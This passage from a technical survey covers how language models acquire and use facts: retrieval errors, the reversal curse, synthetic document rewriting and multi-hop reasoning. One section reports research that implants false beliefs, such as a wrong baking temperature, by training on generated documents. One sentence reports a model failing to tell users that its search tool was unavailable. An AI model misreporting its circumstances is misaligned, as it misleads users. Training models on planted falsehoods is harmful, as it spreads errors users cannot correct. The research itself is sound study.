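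To catch such errors, Sawczyn and colleagues trained a small neural network on the retrieved graph, the question and the proposed answers. It marks each answer as correct or false using the answer's position in the graph and its relation to the entities in the question. Sending the answers marked false back to the original model for another attempt raised the share of questions answered exactly right by 16.9 to 17.6 percentage points. The network needs labelled examples from the system it will check, because different systems make different errors.

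In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) removed search errors by giving Llama 2 7B up to 20 triplets for each question about films, always including those that connected the question to the answer. Each question needed only one such connection, but the model still gave some false answers. The researchers looked for signs of the cause in two measurements.

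One was how much attention the model paid to the connecting triplets while it wrote the answer:

`path reliance = average (attention to connecting triplets − attention to everything else)`

The other, semantic alignment, compares the model's internal vector for each word of the answer with its vectors for the supplied triplets. A low score suggests that the triplets had little influence on the answer.

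False answers were strongly associated with low alignment. They were also more common when the model concentrated its attention heavily on the connecting triplets, even though those triplets contained the answer. Attention to a triplet apparently doesn't ensure that the model uses it correctly. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that isolated triplets provide too little context, so the later parts of each layer rely on knowledge from pretraining instead. Their evidence is a correlation in one older model and doesn't establish that either pattern causes the errors.

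### The same model with search on and off

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of search on false answers directly, by testing GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it. The questions covered legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and another model wrote the follow-up questions.

Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim, so a true claim with an invented citation counted. For programming, Fan and colleagues instead counted whole responses that contained an invented package, function or installation command. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

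| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT's by more than a quarter. It helped most with research and medical questions. But GPT's rate rose slightly on legal questions, and so did Claude's on programming questions.

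Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making models report sources accurately. On research questions, the share of GPT's claims with faulty references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. Claude's share of unsupported claims fell further, from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that models often can't open the PDF of a paper they find, so they write about it without reading it in full.

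Models can also repeat errors later in a conversation. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again. A false claim in the conversation becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next answer.

A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims. In a check of more than 120 research claims, it agreed with people 87.9 percent of the time, so small differences in the table may not mean much. Having to cite sources also makes the test particularly hard for a model that can't search.

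OpenAI found much lower rates on easier questions. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it tested gpt-5-thinking on three sets that ask for long factual answers. These tests break each answer into separate claims and check them one by one. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give these figures:

| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
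|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Most topics in tests like LongFact have extensive web coverage, which helps explain why the model made so few errors even without search. Fan and colleagues chose subjects with less coverage and asked for more detail.

Ordinary use falls between these two tests. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7 and 22.0 percent, so a large share of the errors that remained with search available depended on the model. The chart doesn't include figures with browsing off.

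Newer models make fewer factual errors, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from search. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not compare results with search on and off. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that normally require search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to tell the user that the tool was unavailable.

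## Can a model use a trained fact in forms it was not trained on?

A model trained on a single wording of a fact often can't use the fact in any other form. After training on "The Orrin Bridge was designed by Mira Solt", it may complete that sentence correctly but fail when a user asks who drew up the plans for the bridge, or which bridge Solt designed. Models have much less trouble with such questions when the fact is in the prompt. Training on varied rewritings of the original documents narrows the difference, but this can require hundreds of times as much text as the originals contain.

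### Questions in new words

In a 2023 paper in their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how badly one wording can limit a model. They used invented biographies like those in their storage experiments, this time for 100,000 people, with one sentence for each of six details. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies until it can reproduce them.
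2. Fine-tune it on questions about half of the people, so that it learns the question format.
3. Ask it the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies it has also memorized.

The table shows accuracy in the last step for different kinds of training text.

| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words | 41% |
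| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the model and training settings the same, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. With one biography per person, even a 682-million-parameter model failed after 1,350 passes.

To find the reason, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal vectors at different points in the person's biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could rarely predict the employer until just before it appeared in the text. The model had apparently linked the employer to the birth date, birthplace and university earlier in the biography, rather than to the person's name. A question that contains only the name lacks those clues. The birth date always came right after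 the name, and the model correctly answered 33 percent of the questions about it. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

The model could also learn to answer questions about people whose biographies had not been rewritten. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent. Adding five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people, called "celebrities", raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, but adding general text did not have this effect.

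A model that has already been trained on varied text about many people and places may extract new facts more easily than a model trained from scratch. Davidson and colleagues trained models on ten wordings of each invented fact, and most could then answer questions in forms that never appeared in training. The researchers prompted the models to reason before answering, which may have helped. Training on ten paraphrases also helped the models that Ovadia and colleagues tested, although retrieval still did much better.

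### Facts in reverse

Training on many wordings of a fact doesn't help a model use it in reverse if every wording has the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Each fact had 30 wordings, which either all gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", or all gave the description first. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest model.

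| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

In the reverse direction, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Using a larger dataset or adding other facts in both orders made no difference.

The simplified memory that Kaplan and colleagues use to explain forgetting also shows why reversal fails. Training on the fact that Solt designed the Orrin Bridge raises the score of "Solt" when the bridge is the subject. For the reverse question, Solt is the subject and the bridge is the answer, so the change in the score is

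`η u_Bridgeᵀ(u_Solt − ū) × (k_Bridge · k_Solt)`

This number need not be large or even positive. To learn the reverse direction, the model needs an update that links the key for Solt to the answer vector for the bridge. It gets that update only from text in which it has to predict the bridge after seeing Solt's name. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis of actual training with a similar conclusion.

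Experiments with other training objectives support this account. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. These methods improved reversal only when the model had to predict the first entity as well as the second. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact it could use both ways.

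*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that word order was responsible for reversal failures; misunderstanding the relation doesn't seem to be the cause. The study used controlled data from a knowledge graph to separate the effect of word order from the model's grasp of inverse relations. When training included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

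Swapping the two names in a fact is a fair test only if the original fact supports the reversed statement, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "Mira Solt was born in Tartu" isn't enough to answer "Who was born in Tartu?", because many other people were born there too.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because they chose pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the first question correctly, and because its training to protect privacy may have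 affected some answers. The original Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

Reversal is still a problem in more recent work on fine-tuning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists it as a representative failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 1 billion parameters scored near zero on reversed questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and 50 percent after they changed the training data. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier remedy, which is to train the model on each text both forward and backward while keeping names intact. A model trained on "Orrin Bridge was designed by Mira Solt" would also see "Mira Solt by designed was Orrin Bridge".

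The largest current models can answer questions about most well-documented facts in both directions. Calderon and colleagues tested recall with questions in both directions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed for most of the facts. But pretraining text probably states many of those facts in both orders, so the result doesn't show what these models would do with a new fact that a developer had trained in only one order.

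### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Retrieval avoids much of this difficulty, because a model can usually reverse a fact that it reads in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or putting the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long prompts confused the model and many facts appeared in more than one document. They graded each question by checking which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

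One study first used the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. With the facts in the prompt, the model's accuracy on reversed questions was almost perfect. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it was near zero, well below chance, because the model always selected names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question described.

Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage in a test with 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Unfamiliar words may make a long prompt harder for a model to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell considerably.

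Another test used 69 syllogisms. In one, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Models fine-tuned on the premises reached some correct conclusions, perhaps because word associations lead to the right answer in certain syllogisms. Putting the premises in the prompt instead worked much better.

The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, probably because other facts provided clues. A model trained on "eagles have wings", for example, can associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better for reversals and syllogisms. Neither method did well when the articles stated only which larger group a category belonged to and the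 model had to infer everything else about it.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve the training data, in two ways:

- Give the model one sentence and ask for rewordings and conclusions. The prompt includes examples of reversed statements.
- Put all the documents in the prompt, choose one of them, and ask for everything that follows from it in combination with the others.

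Fine-tuning on the original documents plus this new text greatly improved the results. It did about as well as the prompt on the celebrities, and better in many of the other tests. The model had already reversed the facts when it generated the new text, and training then stored the results, so this doesn't mean that the weights had become able to reverse facts by themselves. The method can only prepare a model for questions whose answers the generated text covers.

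The results come from one family of models that is now old. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on syllogisms when the facts were in its prompt than when it had been fine-tuned on them in the ordinary way, so the advantage of putting facts in the prompt depends on how well a model can use them there.

### Rewriting documents before training

To use this approach on real documents, a developer needs a way to generate a lot of varied text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced a method called EntiGraph:

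1. Ask a language model to list the important entities in a document, including people, places and concepts. For a page on the Orrin Bridge, the list might include the bridge, Mira Solt and Tartu.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, give the model the document again and ask it to discuss how they are related. One of the resulting texts might connect the bridge with Tartu, even if no sentence on the page does.
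3. Continue pretraining on all the generated text, mixed with some ordinary text to limit forgetting.

In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo turned 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, containing 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of text, about 350 for each original token. On 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 39.5 percent before training and 56.2 percent after two passes through the generated text. Training on the original articles instead lowered its score.

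Each doubling of the amount of generated text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Accuracy rose much more slowly with simple rephrasing, which Yang, Band and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens.

They also built a mathematical model to explain the curve. It treats a document as a random network of entities in which some pairs have a stated link. At each step, the generator picks a pair, and if a chain of stated links connects them, it writes the connection out. The language model memorizes what it reads and infers nothing more. After t steps, the share of pairs it knows is approximately

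`p + C (1 − Σ μ(k) (1 − a_k)^t)`

where p is the share of pairs linked in the original text and C is the further share that chains of links can connect. Some pairs are easier to connect than others, so μ(k) gives the share of pairs that have a chance a_k of being filled in at each step. In a very large network where each entity has two outgoing links on average, C is about 0.64. The formula matches the measured accuracy closely. It also predicts that growth will eventually level off, because rewriting can't supply facts that don't follow from the documents.

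RAG scored 60.4 percent with the same Llama model, 4 points more than EntiGraph. Training gave 80 percent of the improvement that retrieval did, even though the search found the right article for 99.6 percent of questions. The model's small size partly limited both scores, since GPT-4 scored 86.1 percent with the full article in its prompt.

Yang, Band and colleagues also gave the trained models an article's title and author and asked for a summary from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles made more false claims but added few important points. The EntiGraph model included more of the important points, with only a small increase in false claims.

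Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to rewrite each document. Their method has two stages before training:

1. Give the model a document and ask it to suggest ways of studying it. It might propose putting events on a timeline, making up questions, explaining an idea by analogy or linking a fact to something familiar. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to prepare for.
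2. Apply each suggestion separately to the document, which produces many different texts about the same facts.

For each method in the table except simple repetition, they generated about 4 billion words and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. SimpleWikiQA consists of 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source, and FinanceBench asks about companies' financial filings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its Active Reading results are for the version that prepares the model for a particular test.

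| Method | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Training on the original documents | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| Original model with the right document | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, a small model trained with Active Reading matched the same model given the right document in its prompt instead. But the small model was poor at answering from documents, whereas an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.6 percent with the document. On FinanceBench, the model trained with Active Reading scored far below even the small model with the document, which Lin and colleagues attribute to questions that require reasoning as well as recall.

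Variety again seems to explain the gains. Most of the answers appeared in the generated text whichever method Lin and colleagues used, and the question-answer pairs covered the most. But the texts from Active Reading varied much more than the paraphrases or the question-answer pairs did. Adding more paraphrases or question-answer pairs eventually stopped helping, while results from Active Reading were still improving at 4 billion words.

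Accuracy on SimpleWikiQA fell substantially when the training set included 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles. The model often gave plausible false answers. For example, it named Geoffrey Hinton when asked who received a particular award in 2010, but he had won it in another year. Lin and colleagues recovered the original accuracy by using a learning rate 30 times higher and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, but they don't know why the ordinary text helped.

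Applying the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles generated 1 trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA set, up from 7.3 percent. It beat a Llama model 50 times its size, which scored 17.1 percent, but fell far below what retrieval can achieve. A small model can get much closer to the accuracy of retrieval when it memorizes one collection than when it memorizes an encyclopedia.

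### Predicting which facts will transfer

Whether a model can state a fact is a poor guide to whether it can build on it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call facts "active" if they help a model learn something new and "inert" if the model can only recall them. They tested facts that models had learned in pretraining:

1. Choose a familiar relation, such as the continent in which a place lies.
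2. Assign each answer a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra".
3. Fine-tune the model on some of the places with their animals, presented as emblems in a novel. The text says that the emblem of Paris is a crab but never mentions continents.
4. Ask for the animals of other places. A model that uses what it knows about continents should answer "crab" for Munich.

All 11 models learned every training example, but success on the remaining places differed greatly between relations. The best predictor was what Mehri and Schütze call linearity. Before fine-tuning, they took the model's internal vector for each place, reduced it to 16 numbers, z, and fitted a simple classifier to predict the continent:

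`probabilities = softmax(Wz + b)`

Here W and b are fitted numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If this classifier can identify the continents of places it was not fitted on, the relation is highly linear.

Across 70 relations, the correlation between linearity and success on new places was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation with recall, the model's ability to name the right continent in the first place, was only 0.63 to 0.74. Linearity remained a good predictor after controlling for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

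The models' errors supported the same conclusion. For example, a model that answered "zebra" for Munich had apparently treated it as a city in Asia. Across all relations, the three continents that the classifier ranked highest accounted for 21.5 percent of such errors, compared with 8.8 percent when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers.

This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a simple classifier could read a person's details from their name only when the model could answer questions about that person. A developer could use such a classifier to check in advance which existing knowledge a model is likely to build on. But Mehri and Schütze did not test newly trained facts, and their result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making a fact more linear would make it more useful.

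### Related tasks and direct challenges

A model trained on a new fact should use it for more than answering questions about it. For example, a model taught that Mira Solt designed the Orrin Bridge should include the bridge in a guide to her work without a reminder. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this with 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. False facts are a demanding test because most of them conflict with what the model already knows.

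The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, and a language model used the description to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each generated document with a marker. Without the web pages and markers, the trained model tended to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

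Slocum and colleagues compared this with a persuasive instruction in the prompt, the best of 20 they tried, and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that seem to hold a fact. They gave the models tasks that never mentioned the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery or estimating its maintenance costs. The trained and prompted models usually gave answers consistent with 450 °F, but the directly edited model generally did not.

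When Slocum and colleagues told both models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, the trained model changed its answers only slightly, while the prompted model often went back to the true answer. The same happened in a four-turn debate with another model that argued against the false fact. Training was more effective when the documents were more varied, as in the work on rewriting.

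This persistence is useful when the added facts are true. It is a problem when the training documents contain errors, because a user who notices one may not be able to correct it in conversation. If the error is in a prompt instead, removing the false text is enough to fix it.

Training was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

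## What happens when a question needs two or more facts?

A model trained on two facts can often state each of them but fail when a question requires both. It does much better if it writes out the intermediate step, or if both facts are in the prompt. Retrieval can put them there, but only if the search finds every fact, and this becomes less likely as the question requires more facts.

"Where was the designer of the Orrin Bridge born?" is a multi-hop question because the answer depends on two facts: Mira Solt designed the bridge, and she was born in Tartu. Solt is the "bridge entity", meaning the item that links the two facts but isn't named in the question. A trained model has to recall from its weights that Solt designed the bridge, and then recall where she was born. A retrieval system usually has to find a page that names Solt before it can search for her biography.

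### Recalling both facts but failing to combine them

Dai and colleagues measured this failure with triplets from a biomedical and an academic knowledge graph. They used LoRA to train models on questions and answers about 1,000 facts at a time, then asked them two kinds of questions that did not appear in training.

Chaining questions have the same form as the one about Solt's birthplace. In one example, the model learned that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to answer which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos, without being given the gene's name.

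Intersection questions ask what two subjects have in common. In one example, the model learned that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone. It also learned a distracting fact, that acitretin can cause tinnitus. The model then had to name the protein that carries both drugs.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

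| Question | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Chaining | 12.4 | 6.8 |
| Intersection | 77.4 | 97.6 |

The model answered 12.4 percent of the biomedical chaining questions correctly. If recalling both facts were enough, it would have answered about 99 percent (0.996 × 0.996). Intersection questions are easier because the model can get them right without combining facts. For example, it can reach the correct answer, "ALB", by recalling what carries acitretin and ignoring propiolactone.

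Larger models had the same problem. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on questions that required chaining facts ranged from 4.6 to 18.2 percent. Accuracy changed little as the number of facts increased from 100 to 10,000.

Dai and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model for each question, using only the facts needed to answer it. With LoRA, about a third of the copies could answer their chaining question. With full fine-tuning, about 60 percent of the Qwen copies could, but only about 30 percent of the Llama copies. The grading was more lenient, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Copies that succeeded usually needed several more passes over the facts after memorizing them.

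### Moving information between layers

The model might fail because it lacks the information, or because it can't use the information it has. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues developed a test called self-patching. At each layer, a model computes a vector for every token in the text. The test moves one of these vectors to a different layer:

1. Give the trained model a chaining question, such as the one about the Orrin Bridge. Save the vectors for the subject, "Orrin Bridge", from every layer.
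2. Run the same question again. At one layer, replace the subject's vectors with those saved from another layer.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Self-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 50.4 percent of the biomedical chaining questions. On the academic questions, it raised accuracy from 6.8 to 31.0 percent. Self-patching adds no outside information, so missing facts can't explain many of the failures. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores new facts in layers where the process that combines facts can't use them.

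The most effective patches moved vectors into the middle layers, often from late ones. This is possibly because the vectors for "Orrin Bridge" come to represent Solt only in the late layers, when too few layers remain to look up her birthplace. Moving them back to the middle would leave enough layers for the lookup. However, this doesn't explain why patches from early layers also worked.

The 50.4 percent is an upper limit, because a question counts as solved if any patch works, and a model with 28 layers allows 784 combinations. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted vectors from unrelated questions, which raised accuracy only to 19.4 percent. But they inserted each vector only at the layer it came from, so the control had far fewer chances to succeed.

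Other evidence makes luck a less likely explanation. Vectors from a question about the single fact worked at mostly the same pairs of layers as vectors from the chaining question. In training runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch usually gave the right answer as soon as the model had memorized the facts, though the model could rarely answer without a patch at that point.

No one could use self-patching in a working system, because finding the right patch requires knowing the answer. Dai and colleagues therefore changed the training so that the middle layers would resemble the late ones:

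`L = L_answer + λ · average( ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖² )`

L_answer is the usual loss on the answer. The vectors h_middle and h_late represent the subject halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, and the average is over the subject's tokens. Training treats h_late as fixed, so the added term, weighted by λ, moves only h_middle toward h_late.

With λ = 1, accuracy on chaining questions rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent in the 3-billion-parameter one. Two Llama models gained about 2 percentage points each. The method was not tried on the 7-billion-parameter model. Recall of single facts stayed at about 98 percent or higher.

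The method needs no multi-hop questions for training, but models using it still got more than four in five of these questions wrong. It is also unclear why the method helps. In a pilot test with two layers in the first half of the model, pulling the later layer toward the earlier one helped about as much as pulling the earlier layer toward the later one, so the benefit may not depend on moving information from a later layer to an earlier one.

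### Writing out the intermediate step

A model can avoid this problem by writing "The designer was Mira Solt" before it gives the birthplace. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) compared answers with and without this kind of intermediate step in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. Each question-and-answer pair appeared in 30 wordings.

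For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, some answered with written steps and some without. This gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. The test used the other 243 couples. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

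Balesni and colleagues considered whether the models stored the facts in the wrong order. A model's layers run in sequence, so it has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts were spread randomly across layers, about half the pairs should be in the right order, so accuracy should be about 50 percent. They also forced the right order by training the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones. Accuracy without written steps stayed at about chance.

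This result makes it less likely that location is the whole problem. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent an entity differently when it is the answer to a question than when it is the subject of one. In the simplified memory that Kaplan and colleagues use to explain forgetting, training on the bridge teaches the model to produce the answer vector u_Solt. But the model stores Solt's birthplace under a different vector, the key k_Solt. Without written steps, it has to turn u_Solt into k_Solt partway through its calculation. If it writes "Mira Solt", it can read the name back as ordinary text, which gives it the key.

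Models can sometimes combine facts without written steps. They did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt alongside facts about ten other couples. They could also combine a newly learned fact with an older one. In a test with 17 sets of invented people, Llama 3 8B learned facts such as a person's favorite programming language and was then asked who created that language. It recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones, but correctly answered only about 20 percent of the combined questions. If recall were the only obstacle, it would have answered about 64 percent.

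Newer models are better at combining facts from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post, tested them on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Without writing out intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of questions that required two facts and 34 percent of those that required three. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 percent and 7 percent, respectively. These results don't show how well such models combine facts that a developer adds later.

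Writing out the steps doesn't always solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write them out, its accuracy on chaining questions rose from 12.4 to 39.0 percent, still far below its accuracy on single facts. They trained the model only on direct answers, whereas Balesni and colleagues included examples with written steps. On intersection questions, asking for steps lowered accuracy from 77.4 to 39.8 percent, though the grader also rejected answers that lacked the required label.

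Another solution is to store the combined fact, as EntiGraph can do when it rewrites documents before training. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of facts, and a developer can't predict every question.

### When training appeared to beat retrieval

Yang and colleagues found that supervised training had a large advantage on multi-hop questions about recent events. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in the United States in 2024, after the cutoff dates of their three models, and generated more than 10,000 four-option questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

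| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| RAG | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| SFT | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

For Mistral, SFT scored 16 points higher than RAG. But the fine-tuned models had several advantages that have little to do with storing facts.

One difference was the answer format. Yang and colleagues used SFT to train a classification head, the added output layer mentioned earlier, while the other models had to predict the letter of the right option. The three worked examples in the RAG prompt gave much less practice than thousands of training questions. The classifier could also learn to spot signs of a wrong option, such as an implausible date or unusual wording, without knowing anything about the event.

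The training and test questions also came from the same passages. For each 200-token passage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote two training questions and GPT-4 wrote two test questions, so a training question might contain the same fact as a test question, or even the same combination of facts.

Results on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, suggest that format matters a lot. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy from about 35 to about 80 percent in each of seven subjects. The gain was nearly as large as on the 2024 events, even though the training questions were not paired with test questions in this way. Many of these science facts may have been in the pretraining data, so practice with the format could have helped the model use them.

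The setup also put continued pretraining at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues attached their LoRA adapters only to the attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a small model learned almost no new facts when only those layers changed. Yang and colleagues also describe cutting training sequences to 300 tokens, although the chunks of event text had 1,000. If this applied to continued pretraining, training left out most of the text.

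Researchers could separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of learning the format by training the classifier on questions about half of the events and testing it on the other half. The training would expose it to the same format but give it no information about the events in the test. If Mistral still scored 75 percent, only about 6 of its 81 points would depend on training on those events. Testing the classifier with the options but no question would show how often it can pick the right answer from the options alone.

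Training did badly in a stricter test by Dai and colleagues, who essentially taught the model the separate facts and asked it to write an answer that combined them.

The events test also provides little evidence about multi-hop search, because all the information for each question was in a single short passage that one search could find. Retrieval is much harder when the facts are on separate pages.

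### How search errors compound

When a question needs several searches in a row, a mistake in any of them can leave out a needed page. If r₁ is the chance of finding the first page and r₂ is the chance of finding the second once the system has the first, the chance of finding them all is

`r = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ`

If a system finds the right page 80 percent of the time at each step, it finds both pages for 64 percent of two-step questions and all four pages for 41 percent of four-step questions. The product of the success rates at each step replaces retrieval recall in the earlier formula for RAG accuracy.

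The formula counts only searches that succeed at every step. A system can sometimes recover from a mistake, but a wrong page also makes the next search harder. For example, if the system finds an article about the engineer Jonas Brandt by mistake, it may then look up Brandt's birthplace.

In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a chain retriever carries wrong passages into later searches. A chain retriever embeds the question to find the closest passage, then embeds the question and that passage together to find the next one. They tested it on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four facts. On four-step questions, the share of searches that included a wrong passage from an earlier step rose from 19 percent at the second step to 89 percent at the fourth.

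The retriever found another needed passage 67 percent of the time when all the earlier passages were right, but only 28 percent of the time when at least one was wrong. Harder questions explain part of this difference, because they cause more errors at every step. To measure the effect of the wrong passages, Qiu and colleagues deleted them from 1,358 of these searches, which raised the success rate by about 11 points, from 20.8 to 32.1 percent.

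The retriever had been trained only on correct earlier passages, so its training included no examples of recovering from an error. Qiu and colleagues replaced half of its training examples with searches it had run itself, including those with mistakes. In each case, they trained it to find the earliest passage still missing. They collected new searches after every training pass so the examples reflected its current mistakes. The table shows how often each version found a needed passage next, starting from the same searches.

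| Wrong passages so far | Ordinary training | Training on its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from searches that had already gone wrong. Qiu and colleagues then had a language model answer each question using the top five passages. Its answers matched the reference exactly on 44.1 percent of the questions, compared with 25.9 percent when the passages came from a single search.

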